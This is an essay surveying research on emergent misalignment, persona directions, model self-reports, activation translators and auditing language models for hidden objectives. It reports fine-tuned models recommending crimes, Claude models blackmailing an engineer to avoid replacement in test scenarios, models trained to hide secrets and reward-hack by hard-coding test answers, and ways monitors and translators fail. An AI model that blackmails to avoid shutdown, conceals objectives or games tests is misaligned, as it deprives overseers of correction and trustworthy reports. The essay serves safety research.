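In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code that the request hadn't asked for. Afterwards the model also misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) says that such models praise dictators and recommend crimes. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions they had selected, and in 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

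*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two controls. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The second control is more informative because the code is much the same, but the answer implies something different about whoever gives it. Someone who supplies a flawed program to a security class is being helpful, unlike someone who slips one to a customer.

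The effect also occurs outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. In every subject, bad advice produced broad misconduct and good advice did not. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

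The effect is less dependable than these results suggest. When Nadaf fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the insecure code led to misaligned answers in 1.8 to 5.2% of samples and the educational version in 4.5 to 8.0%, so the educational version failed as a control. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect very sensitive to minor properties of the training data. Misaligned models seemed to recover after a few good examples largely because the good and bad answers differed in length.

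### Directions for a character

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for what the bad advice had changed inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million dictionary entries and ran the model on the same questions before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 entries whose activity had risen most and steered the model with each. Ten had an especially strong effect on misconduct. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Several others responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

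Adding the toxic-persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed such answers. The toxic-persona entry's activity also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, this activity had already risen noticeably but the model still scored zero on the misconduct test, so an auditor who relied on that test would have missed the change.

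*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results with four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and brought misaligned models almost back to their original rate of such answers. The researchers searched a million web documents for the origins of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

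Another method starts from a description of a trait. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the experimenter collects activations from a model that is showing the trait and from one that is not, and subtracts the averages:

persona vector = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

A persona vector can be computed as the difference between a model's average activations under two opposing instructions, such as to be evil and to be kind. Adding the vector to the model's activations strengthens the trait, subtracting it weakens the trait, and scoring activations along it can help monitor the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors extracted early in pretraining still steered the finished model. Fine-tuning on bad advice may therefore strengthen a character that the model could already portray.

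Nadaf tested this idea by extracting a persona subspace before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, any difference in the activations had to come from the description of the speaker. Four dimensions captured most of what mattered in each of four unrelated subject areas, and the four subspaces overlapped about 650 times as much as random subspaces would.

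Nadaf then removed this subspace from the activations throughout a fine-tuning run. This cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. Adding the subspace to a model without harmful fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. This comes close to passing Davies's common-cause test, since one small change affected behaviour on many subjects. However, removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in its training data, so the narrow and broad misbehaviour may not be separable. The disposition also survived three different edits meant to clear the subspace from the weights after training.

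Models given different kinds of bad training also seem to change in similar ways. Nadaf compared models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports, and found that they shared a direction with a similarity of 0.90, against 0.11 for the comparison baseline. In GPT-4o, however, the resulting characters differed. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while steering with a satire feature did increase factual errors. "Misaligned" therefore seems to cover several related traits, each with its own direction.

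### A direction for flattery

Suppose the auditor finds a direction that makes the assistant flatter people. The auditor can measure it and turn it up or down, but it need not mean "I will flatter the manager," because no part of it stands for the manager or for the future. If the assistant is blunt with the manager despite a high score, that sentence would be false, whereas the direction would only have failed to produce its usual effect.

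Adding and subtracting directions also differs from combining words in a sentence. Subtracting the flattery direction might make the assistant rude, whereas someone who says they won't flatter the manager may just intend to be polite. Researchers have combined persona vectors by adding them, but the order doesn't affect the sum, so flattery plus caution is the same vector as caution plus flattery. A system that could only add directions in this way could not distinguish "A is more reliable than B" from "B is more reliable than A".

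A trait direction can still have content. The toxic persona is active both when GPT-4o reads a villain's words and when it produces such words itself, and Nadaf's subspace carries information about who is speaking. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values, style and other characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents. If the state for a reckless persona is active while a model writes its own reply, we could read it as representing the proposition that the speaker of this reply is reckless. But the subject of that proposition comes from where the state is active, much as part of the plan to end a line in "rabbit" came from the line break.

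Even on this reading, the proposition describes a character and does not mention robbing banks. The network produces the suggestion of a robbery by continuing such a speaker's answer to a question about money. An auditor who could read "reckless speaker" from the activations would have good reason to stop the model, but would still have to run it on many questions to learn what it does.

### Models that name their own traits

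Some models can describe a trait that their training never named. In a separate study, Betley and colleagues trained models to choose the riskier of two options without labelling either as risky. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models answered "Risk-seeking" when asked how they would describe their predisposition in deciding between two lotteries. If this worked reliably, an auditor could learn about the assistant's preference for A by asking it.

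One explanation is that training stores the sentence "I am risk-seeking" in some form, and the model retrieves it. The other is that the model has only the tendency and composes the sentence when someone asks, so there would be no sentence to find before the question.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied the effect in Gemma 3 12B. Fine-tuning one layer on risky choices worked much like adding a constant vector to the activations. The vector pointed in nearly the same direction whether the model was reading one of its training choices or an account of the Battle of Trafalgar. The researchers then kept the weights fixed and trained a single vector to produce the risky choices, and the model with that vector added also described itself correctly. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions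 for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, did the same with insecure code. With their vector added, the model described itself accurately 87% of the time, compared with 85% for a model with a minimal fine-tune.

The training rewarded only choices, but the vector also changes how the model describes itself, which suggests that its choices and descriptions depend on something in common. Wang, Engels and colleagues propose that the model already has a representation of risk that many of its processes use, and that training pushes the activations towards it. If so, a question about the model's own character would set the topic, and the vector would determine what the model says about it.

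But the vector might only make words about risk more likely. When the researchers translated a vector learned from cautious choices into vocabulary, the top words included "cautious" and terms for lowering or reducing in several languages. One of the test questions asks for a single word saying whether the model prefers risk or safety. A model with a general bias towards the word "risk" would pass without describing itself. To check for this, an experimenter could ask the same model about the preferences of a cautious neighbour. If it calls the neighbour a risk-taker too, its answer about itself is weak evidence that it was describing itself.

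A bias towards certain words can't explain every self-report. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make decisions by weighing several attributes, using randomly chosen weights. The models could then report the weights fairly accurately without seeing any of their own choices. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have learned them by imitating a character from the web. They must have either stored a description of the weights or worked one out from the process that makes their decisions, perhaps by considering a few cases without writing them out.

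Tendencies that depend on a trigger offer another test. A model that stores a sentence such as "I take risks when I see the trigger" should be able to report it at any time, but a model that composes its answer from an active tendency would have little basis for an answer while the trigger is absent. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks only after a trigger. Gemma learned this almost perfectly but could not report that it had a trigger. This favours composition, but not decisively, because Betley and colleagues had more success with the same kind of question.

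### Saying one thing and doing another

If models compose self-descriptions from their tendencies, changing a tendency should change the description, and if they act on a stored self-description, changing it should change their behavior. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested both predictions on four open-weight models. They measured behavior with two games, in which each card turned over or pump of a balloon can increase a reward but risks losing it, and self-description with two questionnaires, one on general personality and one on willingness to take risks. They then steered the models with directions from different sources and counted an effect only if it clearly exceeded that of random directions.

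| Source of the direction | Tests in which conduct changed | Tests in which self-description changed |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of personalities | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent effects |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

Most of the instructions' effect on conduct came from surface cues, such as a preference for larger quantities, although the instructions seem to connect conduct with self-description. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed these cues from the directions, only 32% of the effect remained. They also combined a direction that changed conduct with one that changed self-description, giving the two opposite signs. In 69 to 89% of cases, the models then acted more riskily while describing themselves as more cautious, or the reverse.

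The result in the first row is strong evidence that these models don't act on a stored self-description. The second row is weaker evidence against composition. Directions from a model's choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other, so they may have encoded something like "turn over more cards" rather than a taste for risk. Gemma had learned from many different written choices, which may be why its vector affected both what it chose and how it described itself.

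Composition therefore fits the fine-tuned models better, but a composed sentence can draw on material that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. If the purchasing assistant says that it favours established suppliers, the auditor should suppress the suspected cause of the preference and ask again. If the assistant no longer says so, its answer probably depended on that cause. If it still does, it may be repeating the company's instructions or a common opinion about purchasing software.

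### Training with reasons and training on cases

Developers try to produce good traits as well as prevent bad ones, and their results show how far a trained change can spread. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios, the models sometimes took harmful actions to achieve a goal or avoid being replaced. In one scenario, a model about to be wiped could blackmail the engineer responsible over an affair it had read about. Across three such scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

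The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar cases in which the assistant behaved well. Misconduct fell only to 15%. When the assistant in the training examples also reasoned about its values, misconduct fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data, to about 1%. They then tried training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model never has to resist a temptation itself. This achieved the same improvement with one twenty-eighth of the data.

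Training on cases also did not reduce misconduct in a broader automated audit, where the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included cases like the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail in those tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

The advice differed from the cases in more than its reasons, so the experiment doesn't show that the advice taught Claude a principle that it then applied to its own dilemmas. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%. The rewriting could have changed the recommendations, the reasons and the tone together. "Reasons" here means explanations that the user sees, so the experiment also doesn't show that the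 model goes through the same reasons before it acts.

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the character a model portrays affects its behavior. They think a model facing an unfamiliar dilemma may treat it as the opening of a dramatic story and continue as an AI in fiction would. Claude Sonnet 4 did misbehave more often when the AI in the scenario had another name. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Careful reasons might work the same way, by portraying a conscientious speaker.

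Models learned some propositions from the documents, since those that remembered the constitution better also tended to behave better. But after this training, models answered questions about Claude's beliefs differently from questions about their own, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently store a description of Claude without fully treating it as a description of itself.

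OpenAI had less success with a similar method. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about aligned or misaligned AI made no substantial difference to behaviour in more realistic tests of conversation and independent work. Documents about misaligned AI did worsen behaviour in situations close to their subject, but this effect mostly disappeared once the model had learned to reason. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

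The effects of good training can spread as far as those of harmful training. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on correct health advice. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned.

### Whether broad change needs a general principle

A model fine-tuned on insecure code can learn to harm people in general. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that this misconduct is broad but uneven across questions, whereas we might expect a model that had acquired a principle such as "harm the user" to apply it wherever it had an opportunity. The model's activations on those questions before the harmful fine-tuning partly predicted where the misconduct would appear. Its spread therefore depends on how the model already processed each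 question, as well as on what it learned from the code.

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists several explanations that need no such principle. One is that training strengthens a persona. Another is that training finds a broad change of character more easily than a change confined to code. A third is interference between features, whose directions overlap slightly because of superposition. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.2, pushing the activations 10 units along the first also moves them 2 units along the second. Training that strengthens a feature for insecure code could therefore also strengthen one for malice, without the model connecting the two.

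Nadaf compared two explanations of this kind. The first is that bad examples are evidence about their author, and the model updates its representation of the author. The second is that training for a narrow task happens to disturb many unrelated habits. Nadaf spread a fixed number of bad examples over four subjects and found more misconduct than combining separately trained changes would explain. This fits the first explanation, because someone who gives bad advice on four subjects is more likely to be a bad adviser in general. But at the first step of training, ordinary chat pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than insecure code did, so some of the effect must have had nothing to do with the author's character. All these measurements come from one model.

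The purchasing assistant's preference could also be broad without resting on a principle. Suppose the company fine-tuned it on old tenders in which buyers chose famous firms, and it now also favours famous hotels when it books travel. If the auditor still has the version from before the fine-tuning, comparing the two could reveal a direction for prestige that has become more active. Suppressing that direction might remove both preferences, which would show that they share a cause. The auditor could test whether that cause works like a principle by telling the assistant that fame has proved a poor guide to punctual delivery but a good guide to clean hotels. If the assistant relied on the principle that famous firms are more dependable, it should stop favouring A and keep favouring the hotels. If it favoured famous names without relying on that principle, it would probably still favour both.

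## Translating internal activity into sentences

The auditor has to suspect that fame matters to the purchasing assistant before looking for a prestige direction in it. With a tool that wrote out the assistant's internal states in English, the auditor wouldn't need that suspicion. Researchers now have such tools, which produce fluent sentences about what a model plans, suspects or hides. But a tool built from a language model will produce sentences whatever its input, so the auditor still has to find out whether the assistant contained anything like what the sentence describes.

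### A log of thoughts

An ideal version of such a tool would take a full description of an AI system's computation, along with relevant facts about its surroundings, and produce the thought log that Chalmers proposes. His sample log for a chess program lists the goal of winning, the judgement that Qf8 will win, the goal of playing Qf8, and then the move itself.

A log for the purchasing assistant might read:

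- Goal: the company gets its deliveries on time.
- Judge (credence 0.8): A is more reliable than B.
- Action: I recommend A.

If the first line were "Goal: A wins the contract", the auditor would have found the hidden commitment. Chalmers would also like the log to link each attitude to the earlier ones that produced it, which he calls reason logging. Without those links, the auditor couldn't tell whether the judgement about reliability led to the recommendation or merely came before it.

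A complete log may be impossible, because dispositional beliefs arguably include endless disjunctions, such as the belief that A is reliable or B is bankrupt. Chalmers suggests logging only occurrent attitudes, logging only the most significant ones, or letting the user search for attitudes that meet a criterion. Each option would leave gaps. A log of occurrent attitudes would omit the assistant's belief about A while the assistant was processing an invoice from B, and a search would find only the attitudes the user thought to look for.

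Activation translators are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. They are the closest thing so far to a log of a model's thoughts. Because they read activations, they can report only what is active.

### Training a model to answer questions about activations

Early attempts inserted an activation vector into an ordinary language model's input and asked the model to explain it. The results were poor because the model had not been trained to interpret such input. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt developed LatentQA, a method that trains a model for this task. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, a commercial language model writes a prompt that gives the target model some attribute, such as talking like a pirate, along with a question about that attribute and the correct answer. The target model processes the prompt, and a second model learns to answer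 the question from the target's activations.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained translators on a much wider range of questions. Each translator, called an oracle, is a copy of the target model with a small set of added weights, and it works in three steps.

1. **Collect.** The target model reads a text, and the researchers save some of its activation vectors, for example three vectors from layer 18.
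2. **Insert.** The oracle receives a prompt containing the layer number, one placeholder for each vector and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the program adds each saved vector v to the oracle's own vector h at the matching placeholder.
3. **Answer.** The oracle writes its answer in ordinary words. During training, the researchers adjust the added weights to make the correct answer more likely.

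The formula for the second step is

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. If h has length 50 and v has length 200, the program shrinks v to length 50 before adding it. Only the direction of v affects the answer.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about the target model's instructions, and others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true, adapted from seven existing datasets. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the ones whose activations it had received.

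The researchers could take the right answers from the texts or their labels, but nobody has labels for what a model really believes or wants. An oracle asked about the assistant's goal therefore has to generalise from cases such as instructions written in sentences, and it would probably answer in a sentence even if the goal had another form. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also warns that a translator can memorise superficial links between activations and answers, so good answers alone don't show that it has analysed the activations faithfully.

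Newer designs change the oracle's inputs and training. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives the oracle activations from every layer and devotes a quarter of its training to predicting what the target model will write next. This should make the oracle better at predicting that the assistant will recommend A, but it could do so without identifying a belief or goal behind the recommendation. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses one component to turn the activation into text and a separate model to answer questions from that text alone, so an auditor can check what each answer was based on. However, the first component learns to reconstruct the text that the target model was reading, so it may recover A's brochure and leave out what the assistant concluded from it.

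### Translating without an answer key

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided the need for questions with known answers by training two models together. A verbaliser turns an activation vector h into a short text. A reconstructor, which receives only that text, produces a vector ĥ that should be as close to h as possible. The two models do well only if the text carries the information in h. The researchers score the pair by the share of variance it explains:

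score = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

The pair first trained on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. After this stage, the reconstructions captured a fraction of 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations, and joint training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. Even at 0.7, the reconstruction misses 30% of the variance, which could include a faint commitment.

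The score does not reward readable English. The verbaliser writes in paragraphs because it started by imitating the summaries, and it kept their style, including the bold topic headings, throughout training. That it writes in sentences is therefore no evidence about the form of the internal activity it describes.

To test whether the translation's content mattered, the researchers returned to the couplet about the carrot, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, the translation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, mostly in guesses about how a humorous poem might continue. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the translation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the change worked only about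 half the time. The translation therefore included content that the model was using, even though much of its wording described lines that were not in the poem.

### False details and private codes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such inventions confabulation. If a text refers to a dynasty, for example, the translation may name a king the text never mentions. The theme is usually right, and claims that recur across several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes in the translations. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate of false claims does not fall as training continues.

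Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims in the translations by rewarding true claims and penalising false ones in a short final phase of training. When they did this throughout training, the translations became vague. The reward covers only claims that a judge can check against the text, so it can train a verbaliser not to invent a king the text doesn't mention, but it can't teach the verbaliser whether "the model believes A is reliable" is true.

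Another risk is that the two models develop a code. They might use "a red bicycle" to mean late deliveries, which would make the reconstruction accurate even though the sentence was false. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested for this in an artificial setting where the truth was known exactly. Pairs trained together consistently developed codes in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. Oracles have no reconstructor to share a code with, but their answers can be too vague to test. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a study of released oracles in which about half the free-text answers on safety tasks were too generic to check.

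Anthropic's interpretability team now routinely uses tools that translate internal activity into text. In the team's December 2026 update, Lindsey writes that this translation is proving tractable and that the tools form the basis of monitors the company runs in production. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, but it wants them because models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

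### What the transcript already shows

An auditor can read the tender, the assistant's written reasoning and its recommendation without special tools, so a translator is worth using only if it adds something to these. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that an activation reader can outperform a transcript reader only where the activations contain something the input does not, such as a secret that fine-tuning put into the weights.

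Bazzani and Mossing asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period when a book was written, or the native language of someone writing in English. They gave it either the text itself or translations of its own activations at a few points in the text. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen did better with the translations, so its activations contained information that it could not report from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen with the text alone, so a company could sometimes get the same benefit by giving the transcript to a more capable model.

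Translations were less helpful for explaining why a model had made a mistake. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square beside the correct option in the first 30 and beside a wrong option in the last. If Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square to see whether its answer changed. A judge then tried to tell from a translation whether the square had influenced the answer. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 rounds of training, and changes to the method that raised most other scores did not raise this one.

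They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. They also cite later work in which Karvonen and colleagues found that several methods of reading activations, including autoencoders, were no better than a transcript at predicting whether edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. This is discouraging for anyone looking for dispositional commitments, because the activations from one tender may not show what the assistant would do with different offers.

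### Secret words and a hidden objective

Translators should have an advantage on test models with planted secrets. Karvonen and colleagues used three kinds of these models, which Cywiński and colleagues had built for *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025).

- **Secret word.** Twenty models each learned to help the user guess a word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The word itself did not appear in the training data.
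- **User's gender.** Models learned to answer as if the user were a man, or as if the user were a woman, and to deny knowing which.
- **Coded instruction.** A model learned to follow extra instructions that its prompt contained in an encoded form, without revealing them.

Of the methods Cywiński and colleagues tried for looking inside the models, a sparse autoencoder worked best for the gender secret. For the other two secrets, the best methods used the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer directly into probabilities for words. Their best method overall, which required no access to activations, was to have the model write the user's side of the conversation, starting with words such as "The secret is".

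Oracles did better than all the earlier methods for examining a model's internal activity. They found the coded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best of those methods, and the secret word only 21% of the time, compared with 4%. They also matched or beat the best method that doesn't examine internal activity on two of the three tasks.

A translator that ignored the target model's hidden knowledge could still sound convincing by guessing at the text the model was reading, which researchers call text inversion. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) controls for this by giving identical text to three models that shared the same original weights but had learned different secret words. The translations gave three different answers, which text inversion cannot explain.

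The auditor of the purchasing assistant is looking for something closer to a hidden objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the scoring to get high scores in training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. One technique was to have the model write the user's next message, because a model that has learned to conceal something when writing as the assistant may reveal it when writing as someone else.

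Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the same model to automated investigators. Investigators with a natural language autoencoder found the cause of the model's misconduct more often than those with other tools, and they could do so without access to the data that had caused the misconduct.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Testing tools on a single model gives little evidence about which ones work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, much like a preference for supplier A. They planted each behaviour by training on either 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown it, or conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess, using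 a weaker or a stronger method.

The investigator, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| Extra tool | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many documents for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up many conversations in which the target writes the user's message | 53.2% |
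| A helper model writes many openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. The five that do, including oracles and sparse autoencoders, raised the investigator's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from demonstrations. After the stronger training against confession, the investigator did slightly worse with these five tools than with no extra tool.

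Some effects were much larger than the averages suggest. One behaviour was scepticism towards regulating AI, which appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. Among document-trained models with the weaker training, the investigator found it in one of 16 runs by chatting, eight with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an oracle and 15 with each of two of the helper tools.

One model gave researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback. None of the tools for looking inside the model helped an investigator identify this behaviour. But when the investigator had the model write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and that clue led to the right answer in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. The messages gave an example of the situation that triggered the behaviour, but did not state the behaviour itself.

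Investigators also failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder's output included features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have made the connection, so the figures partly reflect the ability of Claude Haiku 4.5, the investigator model.

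### From a readable sentence to a state inside

If a model was trained on 40,000 documents about its own opposition to AI regulation, a translation that mentions this opposition is not surprising. The translator may be reading the model's memory of those documents, which might be readable even if something else drove the behaviour. A commitment that arises by accident, as when a company fine-tunes its assistant on old tenders, comes with no such documents. The tools' better results on document-trained models are what we would expect if statements are easiest to recover from models trained on them. Marks and colleagues' model does little to ease this concern, because it was also trained on documents and inspired AuditBench's use of them.

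The comparison is not conclusive. Continuing a document suits a model that learned from documents, which explains part of the difference in how easily investigators succeed. Training a model on statements also doesn't guarantee that their content can be read from its activations. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100 fictional people, with 500 biographies and interviews for each. Oracles for the open-weight models recovered details such as a favourite food from the activations produced by a person's name only about 14% of the time, and an oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku did so 35% of the time. The fine-tuned open-weight models could answer over 80% of direct questions about these people but did little better than chance when the same questions required a yes or no, so it is unclear how much information was there for the oracles to recover.

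The secret words are evidence in the other direction, since the oracles sometimes recovered a word that the training data never contained. But they recovered only a word, and the auditor's question supplied the rest of the proposition. Training a model to hint at the moon could make *moon* active whenever it plays the game, without creating any state that represents the proposition that the secret word is "moon".

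A translator could also turn a tendency into a full belief. Suppose the assistant only tends to favour famous names. When it reads A's offer, features for familiarity and approval become active. In ordinary writing, people who approve of a supplier usually think it reliable, so a translator that learned from such writing might well produce "the model believes that A is reliable". *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* discusses evidence that explanations can draw on the translator's own processing instead of the target model's. A question can also presuppose a belief. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* has an oracle choose whether the model "believes" it is in evaluation or in deployment, and reverses the order of the options to cancel any position bias, but this cannot show whether the model has a belief on the matter. The target model's own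 reports have the same weakness, including those produced with the introspection adapters described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, which train a model to describe behaviours it learned in fine-tuning.

Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. Before one reply in Russian, translations of the model's internal activity repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This led researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. In five such conversations, the translations referred to the coming language well before the model used it.

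But the model may not have believed anything about the user. The faulty examples could have taught it to link certain cues directly to Russian, which would also make *Russian* active early. A translator would naturally combine an English message and an active concept of Russian into a claim about the user's background. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by adding a line in which the user says they speak only English. A model that had inferred the user's first language should then answer in English, while one with a direct link might still answer in Russian.

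### Checking a translation

Chalmers notes that theories of mental content usually rely on information (what a state correlates with) and use (how it affects later processing and behaviour). Translators learn mainly from information, while most of the checks an auditor can add concern use.

Suppose a translation reads "the assistant believes A delivers on time." The auditor should first use it to predict what the assistant will do in new tenders. For example, it will insure against late delivery by B but not by A, and will drop A after a bad report. The auditor should then compare these predictions with those of someone who has read only the transcripts. If the transcript reader predicts 280 of 400 new decisions correctly, and a reader who also has translations predicts 312 of another 400, the difference is 8 percentage points, or about 2.6 standard errors. A third reader should receive translations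 from unrelated tenders, to check whether any extra text would have helped.

The auditor can also edit a natural language autoencoder's translation, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with the rabbit. For example, the auditor could change "A is more reliable than B" to "B is more reliable than A" and add the resulting difference to the activations. If the assistant then insured against A instead of B, that would be evidence that the arrangement of A and B matters inside the assistant as well as in the text. A paraphrase with the same meaning should have almost no effect. If it had as much effect as the reversal, the autoencoder's two models would probably be using a private code.

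The auditor also needs models that lack the commitment, such as the assistant before fine-tuning. The auditor should give that version the same tenders and put the same questions about it to the translator. If the translator again produces the answer that the model believes A is reliable, the answer probably comes from A's brochure or from the question.

A harder control would be a copy that tends to choose C without believing that C is reliable. The auditor could train it to choose C in tenders where C's record is no better than its rivals'. The auditor would then confirm that the copy still chooses C after reading that C misses its deadlines, and that it insures against late delivery by C as readily as by anyone else. If the translator still reports that this copy believes C is reliable, it is constructing beliefs from tendencies, and it could have produced its sentence about A the same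 way.

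## Choosing what a lie detector should detect

An auditor who doesn't trust a translator's sentences could settle for a lie detector, which estimates whether a particular statement is a lie. The detector may be a probe, a second model or a set of questions. By the usual definition, a model lies when it states something it believes to be false. A lie therefore needs both a statement and a belief that contradicts it, and the assistant can favour supplier A without either.

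The assistant is lying if it writes that supplier A has never been late while believing that A missed three deadlines. If it believes what it wrote, it is only mistaken, and a good lie detector should not flag it. If it lists A's real strengths and leaves out supplier B's discount, every sentence may be true. If it says that it treated all suppliers equally, but has no belief about favoring A, its statement is false but not a lie. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, point out that lie detectors score only assertions, and that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

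Strategic deception means trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. It overlaps with lying but is not the same. Leaving out B's discount could be strategic deception without a lie. A model that gives a wrong answer because the user asked for one says something it believes is false, but deceives nobody. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* suggests known falsehoods as an easier target than deceptive intent, arguing that a deceiver must at least be able to say false things knowingly. But a deceiver may never need to say anything false if it can mislead the manager with true statements.

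### Passive, conditioned and tactical deception

Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda adapt a scale of deception from research on animals. Passive deception doesn't depend on anything the deceiver does, as when a stick insect looks like a twig. Conditioned deception is a response to a cue. An opossum plays dead, for example, and a dog that only wants to play outside may learn to whine at the door because whining has worked before. Tactical deception is meant to influence what someone believes. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think, and would play differently if the opponent could see the cards.

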